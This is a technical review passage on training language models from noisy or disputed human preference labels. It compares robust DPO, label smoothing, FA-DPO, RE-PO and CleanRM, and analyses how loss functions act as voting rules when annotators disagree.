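Robust DPO also strengthens the pull of wrong labels, but it still works because it strengthens the pull of well-fitted correct labels by the same amount, and there are more of them. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels at a margin of −4, the wrong labels supplied 86% of the summed pull under the logistic loss. Under robust DPO with ε = 0.1 they supply 46%, so most of the pull comes from correct labels.

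### Variance and memorisation

Removing the bias makes the loss on each individual label noisier. For a pair whose true label has margin z, the corrected loss has a variance of

ε(1 − ε) z² / (1 − 2ε)²

At a margin of 2, the standard deviation of the corrected loss is 0.75 for a flip rate ε of 0.1, 1.33 for 0.2 and 4.9 for 0.4, while the clean loss it estimates is only 0.13. As ε approaches one half, correct and flipped labels become almost equally common and nearly cancel, so the denominator 1 − 2ε goes to zero and the variance grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε. But dropping the division also shrinks the differences in loss between good and bad models, so they are no easier to tell apart.

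They prove that the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), for d parameters and n labels. This result requires a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from normalisation, and training data that covers the relevant features well. For neural networks, their bound on the parameter error includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

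The robust DPO loss has no lower bound, so when each pair has only one label, a flexible model can keep reducing the loss by widening the reward gap in favour of the labelled response, even if the label is wrong. The logistic loss also favours ever larger gaps, but its gradient shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, whereas the magnitude of robust DPO's gradient never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε). Label smoothing has its minimum loss at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and training shrinks any larger gap. Its bias can therefore be useful when memorisation is the main danger.

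A wrong estimate of ε also affects the two methods differently. In the example, where the true rate is 0.2, setting ε to 0.1 makes robust DPO fit a preference of 80% instead of 90%. Setting it to 0.25 gives 98%, and at 0.26 or above no finite gap minimises the loss. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore riskier than underestimating it. Label smoothing always has a finite optimum, but a larger ε compresses the rewards more.

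### Robust DPO in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, and label smoothing reached 0.83.

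They also trained separate reward models and optimised a policy against each. The mean reward was 0.78 with the logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Smoothing therefore helped the separate reward model but not DPO, even though the loss and the flip rate were the same.

The true error rate in HH is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. If flips are uniform, even noisy held-out labels allow a fair comparison, because the flips shrink every model's lead over 50% by the same factor. But the best-performing value depends on variance and memorisation as well as the error rate, so it is not an estimate of how many HH labels are wrong. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen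 replies by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to robust DPO. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback prompts without adding label flips. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that adjusts win rates for reply length, robust DPO scored 28.1% with Mistral-7B and 37.3% with Llama-3-8B, below both DPO (28.5% and 40.8%) and label smoothing (29.7% and 41.3%). UltraFeedback's labels come from AI and seem fairly consistent, so there may have been little random noise to correct.

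### Predicting flips from the features of a pair

A single flip rate cannot describe annotators who make more mistakes on long replies than on short ones. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduce in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It uses a third correction, the likelihood of the recorded label once flips are included:

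−log[(1 − ε) σ(z) + ε σ(−z)]

For an isolated pair, this mixture loss fits the same reward gap as robust DPO, so it also recovers a true preference probability of 90% from the 74% seen in the noisy labels. Its average over random flips differs from the clean loss, but the true preference probabilities still minimise that average if the model can represent them. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss and derived label smoothing as an upper bound on it. The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 0.2.

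| Loss | Pull at z = −5 | Pull at z = 0 | Pull at z = 5 | Gap fitted to 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.793 | 0.30 | −0.193 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 1.327 | 0.83 | 0.340 | 2.20 |
| Mixture | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 2.20 |

The mixture loss never exceeds −log ε, and its gradient falls to zero when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label. It is therefore bounded and redescending, like the sigmoid loss, although it comes from an explicit model of the label errors. It is also non-convex, so training can get stuck.

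FA-DPO estimates the flip probability with a logistic regression on six features of the pair: the average and absolute difference of the two replies' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. Swapping the replies leaves all six unchanged. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy, using the mixture loss for both. If the estimated flip probability is one half, the label has no effect on the loss. Above one half, training favors the reply that the label rejected.

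To test the method, Xu and colleagues simulated errors that depend on the same kinds of features. They used a randomly initialised logistic model to give each pair a flip probability, adjusted the model to reach the intended share of flipped labels, and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They gave FA-DPO's regression only the length features so that it wouldn't match the simulation exactly. HH_Golden, one of the datasets, is a version of HH with a large quality gap between the chosen and rejected replies. The table shows the results with 40% of labels flipped. The first number is accuracy on clean test pairs and the second is the win rate against the model before preference training, both in per cent.

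| Model and dataset | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 / 26.9 | 60.9 / 49.1 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 / 56.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.2 / 34.6 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

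FA-DPO's accuracy with 40% flips is close to its accuracy with none. Corrections that use a single error rate barely improve on DPO's accuracy, and robust DPO does worse than DPO in three of the four rows. Robust DPO's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the flip probability of each pair is either 0 or 1. Win rates are less sensitive than accuracy. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, the 40% flips reduced DPO's accuracy from 68% to 52%, but its win rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

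This test strongly favours FA-DPO because a rule based on features of the pair determined every error. Without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73% and DPO's was 68%, but their win rates were nearly equal (66.9% and 67.0%). So there is little evidence so far that FA-DPO's flip model captures real annotators' errors in a way that improves the generated text.

The method also depends on a good initial policy. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with the initial DPO phase and between 77% and 85% without it. The theory does not show that training the policy and the flip model together will correct both if both start out wrong. One theorem shows that the policy is correct if the flip probabilities are, and another shows that the flip model converges to the true flip probabilities if the policy already predicts the true preferences.

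### Inferring which labels are right

RE-PO (robust enhanced policy optimisation) estimates how reliable each annotator is, instead of relating errors to the text. It takes the preference labels, an identifier for the annotator who gave each one, and a starting guess for the annotators' reliability, usually 90%. It then applies expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is whether a label is correct.

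In the expectation step, RE-PO calculates the probability w that a label is right, given the annotator's reliability q and the current margin. With DPO, the calculation amounts to adding log-odds:

log[w / (1 − w)] = z + log[q / (1 − q)]

At q = 0.9, a label with a margin of 2 is right with a probability of 98.5%, and one with a margin of −5 with a probability of 5.7%. In the maximisation step, the policy trains on the loss

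w ℓ(z) + (1 − w) ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + (1 − w) z

This is label smoothing with a separate rate, 1 − w, for each label. Each annotator's reliability then moves a tenth of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the current batch.

While q is above one half, RE-PO never trains the policy toward the opposite of a label, although Cao and colleagues say that a small w has this effect. The algorithm recalculates w from the current margin before every step, so the pull toward the label is w − σ(z), which is always positive for such q. At q = 0.9 and z = −5, the pull is 0.05, so the label has almost no effect.

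This pull is identical to that of the mixture loss with ε = 1 − q. So if all labels share one reliability, RE-PO with DPO is the mixture loss with a flip rate that adjusts during training. Each individual weight then depends only on the margin and that rate.

This matters for the main experiments because the UltraFeedback data has no annotator identifiers, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. It also improved the three other training methods they tried on both models, although label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of method and model. RE-PO outscored Hölder-DPO on both models.

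Not all of these gains are due to robustness. To apply RE-PO to IPO, Cao and colleagues convert the squared loss into a preference probability, σ(2ρ/β), where ρ is the difference between the two log-ratios. This gives a logistic loss with a different scale, even if every label is fully reliable. Comparing it with ordinary IPO therefore also measures the effect of changing the loss's shape.

The gain of 7 points with Mistral-7B also depends on the settings. The win rate was about 31% with a starting reliability of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, and it ranged from 30% to 33% when the speed of the reliability updates was changed. The main results use the settings that scored best on the same benchmark, so the typical gain may be closer to 2 or 3 points.

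MultiPref is a better test of the idea because it identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO assigned most of them a high reliability and a minority a clearly lower one. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B. Cao and colleagues don't report a version with a single reliability shared by all annotators on this dataset, so it is unclear how much the identifiers contributed to these gains.

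They prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true value if the model's preference probabilities are exactly right and not all equal to one half. In a controlled test with a small model and artificial flips, the estimates tracked the true values closely. However, errors in the model's probabilities can bias the estimate. For example, if no labels are flipped and annotators prefer the better text 75% of the time on every pair, but the model predicts 90%, the best-fitting reliability is 81% instead of 100%, because the method counts some honest disagreement as error. A model that has memorised its labels causes the opposite mistake, as it does with Hölder-DPO's estimate, and the estimated reliability approaches 100%.

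### What the labels cannot reveal

FA-DPO and RE-PO both estimate the preferences and the error rates from the same noisy labels. This is impossible for a single pair. If 74% of labels favour text a, the true preference could be 74% with an error rate of 0, 80% with a rate of 0.1, 90% with a rate of 0.2, or 100% with a rate of 0.26. All four combinations produce the same 74%, so no amount of data on that pair can separate them, and the error rate is, in statistical terms, not identifiable.

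Comparisons between several texts help estimate the flip rate if it is the same for every comparison. Suppose A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. At a flip rate of 0.2, 73% of labels favour A over B, and 73% favour B over C. A Bradley–Terry model without flips would then predict 88% for A over C, but only 79% of the labels favour A. This shortfall reveals the flips if the Bradley–Terry model describes the true preferences exactly, but if people's preferences depart from the model, the same shortfall can appear without any errors.

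Even this check fails when each pair can have its own flip rate, because reversing the true preference on a group of pairs and replacing their flip rate ε with 1 − ε leaves the mixture likelihood unchanged. Suppose annotators usually prefer the shorter of two long replies because they value brevity, but the policy has learned from other pairs to favor detail. FA-DPO could estimate that the annotators' labels are mostly correct or that 90% of them are flipped. In the second case, it would train the policy against what the annotators wanted.

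Like any loss that depends only on the margin, RE-PO also cannot distinguish a slip on an easy pair from a considered minority view on a contested one. At a margin of −4 and a reliability of 90%, it gives a label of either kind a 14% chance of being right. Asking the same annotators again could separate the two cases, since they would probably repeat a considered view but not a slip. Most preference datasets don't contain repeated labels from the same annotator.

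Errors on close pairs are hard to find for a different reason. At a margin of −0.5 and a reliability of 90%, RE-PO assigns a flipped label an 85% probability of being right. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied several kinds of error that depend on what the annotator sees. Simulated robots learned to move using a separate reward model, which was trained with the logistic loss on comparisons of short motion sequences. In one condition, errors became more likely as the two sequences became more similar, and in another they depended on the forces in the robot's joints. In a third, Li and colleagues flipped the labels for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. They also combined uncertainty with similarity or joint forces, which makes ambiguous pairs hard to distinguish from annotation errors.

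They flipped between 10% and 40% of labels and tested RIME, a leading method that detects and filters wrong labels and was designed for uniform flips. Its performance deteriorated significantly under some of the feature-dependent errors, and methods with no denoising step outperformed it in most settings. But when the task was to make a simulated walker walk, RIME performed better with errors tied to joint forces than with uniform ones. These are control tasks, so the result may not carry over to text, but it shows that a filter built for the wrong kind of error can be worse than no filter. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that errors on close pairs did about as much harm as uniform flips, but they used ordinary DPO without a filter, so they didn't test this risk.

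### Calibrating with a few clean labels

A small set of trusted labels can provide the missing information. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Cleanlab comparison, use such a set in *CleanRM*. Their method trains a separate reward model on single replies labelled good or bad, not on pairs. It needs a large noisy dataset, a small clean one (5% of the training data in their experiments) and a language model that turns each text into a vector.

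For each text x, a small network estimates μ(x), the probability that annotators mark a good reply as bad, and ν(x), the probability that they mark a bad one as good. CleanRM uses these estimates to convert each noisy label r, which is 0 or 1, into a restored label:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The method then adjusts the network so that the texts with restored labels resemble the texts with clean labels as closely as possible. It measures resemblance with optimal transport, the lowest total penalty for moving one set of points onto the other. The penalty for each match depends on how far apart the two texts and their labels are. Finally, it trains a reward model on the noisy labels with a version of the unbiased correction that allows two error rates per text. When the two rates are equal, the formula is the same as robust DPO's.

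The restoration cannot flip an individual label back, although Pan and colleagues describe it that way. With any valid error rates, a label of 1 becomes at least 1 and a label of 0 becomes at most 0. Only the average over many labels of the same text gives the true probability. The theorem on identifying the error rates relies on such averages, whereas training uses one label per text. If the loss is the square of the label mismatch, error rates of zero are always among the best solutions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method works in practice.

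It did work well in the experiments on three datasets with artificial label flips, whose probability varied from text to text. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than a constant would.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
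| One global error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Estimated rates, mixture-type loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| TrainRef, best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |

Replacing the individual error rates with one global rate removed 46% of the improvement on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, is much smaller. Pan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B against the reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, the share of safe replies was 66.5% without correction, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM.

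The method doesn't seem to need many clean labels. On UltraFeedback, most of the benefit came from the first 60% of the clean set, or about 3% of the training data. With a fifth of the clean set and a flip rate of 0.2, R² was still above 0.47. Applying the method to pairwise comparisons, the usual format for preference data, remains future work.

CleanRM's estimates can only be as accurate as its clean labels. In these experiments, the clean labels were the dataset's original labels before the artificial flips, which for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4's scores. For practical use, Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining clean labels through expert audits or repeated annotation. If the experts value candour and most annotators value tact, the method will estimate high error rates for replies on which the two groups differ, and the corrected loss will move the reward model towards the experts' view.

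## What each loss does when annotators disagree

The results on label flips assume that every pair has a true preference, but there is none when annotators want different things. The reward model then has to favour some annotators over others, and the loss helps determine which.

### Why annotators disagree

Some public preference datasets have one label per pair only because the publisher merged several annotators' labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) obtained the separate labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). Setting aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences, they found that annotators chose different texts on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement,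 often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
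| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference and not annotator error, but the table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its last row covers errors in the replies, which some annotators missed or considered minor, and no row covers careless clicks. Almost any two replies differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for the cause of a disagreement would probably attribute it to one of those differences even if it came from a careless click.

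*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* documents annotators contradicting themselves, which complicates both readings. In PRISM, where people score single replies, it examines 44 cases in which the same person gave identical content clearly different scores. It attributes 25 of them (57%) to "non-attitudes", answers that people give without having a preference, and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. One annotator scored the same routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 57% covers only these inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

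An annotator with a non-attitude has no real preference between the two responses and chooses at random, unlike one who makes a mistake or holds a minority view. If 20% of annotators choose at random on every pair, the effect is the same as randomly flipping 10% of all labels, which symmetric losses tolerate.

Real inconsistency is less evenly spread. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

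Standard reward models barely distinguish pairs that annotators disagree on from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref with the logistic loss. With majority labels, the model gave its preferred text an average win probability of 80% on contested pairs and 79% on pairs with high agreement. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 67%. On an isolated pair, the logistic loss fits the share of annotators who prefer each text, so the loss doesn't force this result. The model apparently couldn't predict from the texts which pairs annotators would disagree on.

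### The loss as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. The annotator's identity is one example. The instructions are another in HH, where some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful reply and others to judge harmlessness. Siththaranjan et al. prove that the logistic loss combines such labels by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total wins in pairwise comparisons. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give each text any score.

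The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each text's score is zero. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, this gives one equation for each text a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ (share of annotators who prefer a to b), summed over all other texts b

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for text *a*, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the text with more actual wins must have the higher score.

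Suppose 60 annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Each annotator labels all three pairs without error. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. A therefore has 120 wins, B has 140 and C has 40. The table shows the scores that minimise each loss, with C's score set to zero.

| Loss | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.63 | 0.85 | B |
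| Squared | 0.53 | 0.67 | B |
| Logistic | 1.24 | 1.55 | B |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Sigmoid | No finite value | No finite value | A |

The logistic fit predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A to B.

The sigmoid loss gives a different winner because at large margins it approaches the 0–1 loss, the share of labels that the model contradicts. The order A, B, C contradicts 80 of the 300 labels, and B, A, C contradicts 100. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it minimises the 0–1 loss. If the majorities form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, and minimising the 0–1 loss gives a ranking that contradicts the fewest labels.

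A symmetric loss doesn't always follow majorities. The unhinged loss is symmetric, but with a penalty on squared scores it ranks texts by wins minus defeats, which puts B first. The sigmoid loss also favours B early in training if gradient descent adjusts the three scores starting from zero. All margins have equal weight at first, so B's score rises fastest. A overtakes B only after the model has largely fitted the unanimous preference for B over C. A short training run can therefore end with B, the Borda winner, ranked first, even though the sigmoid loss would eventually follow majorities.

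There is a case for each outcome. Nobody ranks B last, and 40 people rank A last. B also gives the highest average satisfaction if every annotator's satisfaction drops as much from first to second place as from second to third. But 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the logistic loss would put A first if C, a reply that everyone considers worse than B, were removed. It would also put A first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either reply with C.

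Borda count also rewards insincere labels, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 21 of the 60 annotators who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins. Under majority rule, the 40 others in this example cannot stop A from winning, whatever preferences they report.

Majority rule has a different drawback. A would come first with 51 supporters just as it does with 60, and the others would get their last choice. If the same people formed the majority on every prompt, the rest would never get their way. Under the logistic loss, A comes first only if more than two-thirds of the annotators support it.

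The dependence on which texts are compared also matters in real surveys. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how strongly different political groups favour each answer. Changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could alter the Borda order for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. This dependence persists even with unlimited data.

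### The sign estimator

Borda count and majority rule both count labels, and a label doesn't record how strongly its annotator prefers one text to the other. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim for a ranking by average utility, where utility means how much a person values a text. They prove that the 0–1 loss produces this ranking if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. Symmetry requires that, for any two texts, people who favour the first by a given amount more than average are as common as people who favour it by the same amount less than average.

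Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the text with the higher average utility. If the averages are equal, the deviations cancel and each text gets half the labels. Raising one text's average then raises its share above half. The assumption holds for the Gaussian mixed logit, a standard economic model in which people's tastes follow a normal distribution.

The logistic loss can get the ranking wrong even under symmetry. Aouad and colleagues explain why for a linear model in which each person has a vector β of weights on the features of a text. If feature differences between texts follow a normal distribution, the logistic loss fits weights proportional to

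average over people of w(β) β, where w(β) is the average of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) over pairs

Here u is the difference between the utilities that person assigns to the two texts in a pair. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is largest for people whose choices are nearly random and close to zero for people who almost always choose the same way. If someone already chooses a text 99% of the time, doubling the strength of their preference would add very few labels for it.

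Suppose one person's utility differences are typically about 1 and another's are about 10. The second person's weights should count ten times as much in the average, but under the logistic loss they count only 1.9 times as much. Aouad and colleagues write that people with extremely firm preferences are ignored in the limit, which is incorrect under their own assumptions. The factor w(β) goes to zero, but it shrinks at the same rate as β grows, so the product levels off at about twice the influence of the first person.

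The exact 0–1 loss is hard to minimise because it is flat almost everywhere, so in practice the sign estimator uses the sigmoid loss on a scaled margin, σ(−λz), and raises λ from 1 to as much as 15 during training. This loss is a variant of one already proposed for random label flips, with a new justification based on annotator disagreement.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for the exact 0–1 loss with linear utilities. The angle between the fitted weights and the average weights shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. Standard estimators usually need only four times as many, but more labels can't remove the logistic loss's bias.

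To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated personas based on people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted how likely each persona was to prefer one reply over the other in 43,834 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH. They then fitted a utility vector with 2,880 features to each persona and treated the average vector as the truth. With 200,000 labels, the sign estimator reduced the angular error from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the true ranking from about 12% to 8%. It also beat a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into groups.

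The improvement is substantial, but it may have little to do with disagreement. When Aouad and colleagues doubled the spread of preferences relative to the average, the logistic loss's angular error rose only from 63° to 66°. Most of the original error therefore probably comes from something else, such as incomplete training or the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights from noisy labels. A run with identical personas would show how much of the sign estimator's advantage remains when nobody disagrees.

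The sign estimator also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it. Suppose 70% of people prefer text a to text b by a mild 1 unit, and 30% prefer b by M units. If M is 10, average utility favours b by 2.3. The share of labels for a is

0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−M) = 0.512 + 0.3 σ(−M)

This is above one half however large M is, so the 0–1 loss favours a, as the logistic loss does. Symmetry fails because the strong opponents all lie on one side of the average. When M is 10, the logistic loss fits a gap of only 0.05, which indicates a near tie, whereas the sigmoid loss keeps widening the gap in favour of a.

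Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. The low-income students depend on that information. With only two options, Borda count and majority rule always agree, so switching between the logistic and sigmoid losses can't help. If people could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, least-squares regression would recover the average utility.

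### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda result requires a model that can give every text any score. Real reward models can't do this, and the restriction can make them contradict preferences that all annotators share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer. Each annotator's preferences also follow some weighted sum. Ge and colleagues test two requirements:

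- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one text to another, the model gives it the higher score.
- Majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the model can represent it, the model adopts it.

Convex losses, including the exponential, squared, logistic and hinge losses, can provably violate both requirements, even when every annotator ranks every text.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose 90 annotators judge replies by the sum of length, in hundreds of words, and accuracy, while 10 care only about brevity. They compare four replies. Relative to C,

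- A is 200 words longer and more accurate by 1;
- B is 100 words longer and more accurate by 1;
- D is one word shorter and more accurate by 0.015.

All 100 annotators prefer D to C, and they split 90 to 10 on every other pair. When all pairs are compared equally often, training with the logistic loss gives weights of 1.27 for length and 0.46 for accuracy. The model then scores D about 0.006 lower than C, reversing the unanimous preference.

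The pairs on which annotators disagree cause this error. A and B differ only in length, so separating them requires a large weight on length. Adding a large weight on accuracy would make the gaps between these two replies and C larger than a 90% preference supports. The one unanimous pair has little effect because its texts are similar. The sigmoid loss avoids this error here because equal weights on length and accuracy rank every pair the way the majority does.

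Bounded losses can still fail. Ge and colleagues also consider the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Minimizing the 0–1 loss selects the same ranking when all comparisons are equally frequent. If the model can represent only some rankings, the Kemeny rule still satisfies majority consistency but can reverse a unanimous preference.

Another option is to replace each pair's labels with their majority label before applying the loss. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency for almost any loss that falls as the margin grows. But every rule that uses only the majorities fails unanimity under a linear model. Such a rule can't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one, so when the model has to contradict some majority, it may contradict the unanimous one. This approach also requires several labels per pair, which most datasets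 lack.

Ge and colleagues find a rule that meets both requirements. It counts how many other texts each text beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the texts that the linear model can put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest count. The rule ranks a fixed list of texts by solving a series of small optimisation problems, so it cannot replace the logistic loss in training.

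These results explain why Ge and colleagues credit Borda count with strong theoretical guarantees while Aouad and colleagues say it lacks them. When a model can give any score to any text, Borda count respects unanimity, because a text that everyone prefers to another also has more total wins. But it fails majority consistency, as the example with 60 and 40 annotators shows.

More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the logistic loss can still violate unanimity when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture the same for transformers with a fixed architecture.

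The practical importance of these theorems is uncertain. In each construction, the reversed unanimous preference is between two almost identical texts. The dataset also has to grow with the model. For a hidden layer of width 1,000, the construction uses about 1.5 billion texts. The proofs show that a larger network isn't guaranteed to prevent reversals, but they don't show that reversals are common in ordinary preference data.

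Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the logistic loss respects unanimity, even on pairs absent from the data, when the comparisons are chosen suitably. Their result assumes that the reward is linear, that at least two annotators have different preferences, and that the feature differences between compared texts all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. If the fitted weights contradicted a unanimous preference, rotating them towards it would bring them closer to every annotator's own weights. Because the comparisons are uniform, this would lower the loss for every annotator.

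Both conditions on the data matter. Unanimity can fail if feature differences are longer in some directions than in others, even when all directions are equally common. In a linear model, developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

Majority consistency can fail even with uniform comparisons, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. With two groups of annotators, it would require the model to switch completely from one group's weights to the other's when the first group's support falls from 51% to 49%. A gradual compromise may be preferable.

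### What anonymous labels leave out

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method, whatever its loss, can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels. The example with a mild 70% and a strongly opposed 30% shows why, since its labels are almost identical whether M is 10 or 1,000, and a population in which everyone slightly preferred a could produce the same labels. Aouad and colleagues credit Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang with a general impossibility result in 2025. The same work gives methods whose average utility is within a constant factor of the best possible, even in the worst case, which is a weaker guarantee than finding the best ranking.

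If a dataset links two labels from the same person, a model can estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO's predicted preference probabilities. In a simulation with three groups and 40 possible responses, ordinary DPO favoured compromises between the groups, while the corrected version favoured responses with a higher average utility.

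A stronger method needs a label from every type of annotator on every pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one type prefers text a by 1 and another prefers text b by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both choose a with probability 0.73 × 0.05, or about 3.5%, and both choose b with probability 0.27 × 0.95, or about 26%. When they agree, they therefore choose a about 12% of the time. This equals σ(1 − 3), so we can recover the sum of the two utilities, and hence their average, from the agreed labels.

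The method works only because people sometimes choose against their own preference, and do so less often when they care more. If they never did, the two types would never agree on this pair and the method would learn nothing from it. Discarding the disputed labels also wastes data. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types, for any loss that trains the policy directly and depends on the texts only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

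Shirali and colleagues tested training on agreed labels, using HH pairs relabelled by three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on agreed labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The comparison doesn't count the extra labelling, since they drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

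Average utility is only one possible goal. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of goal a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

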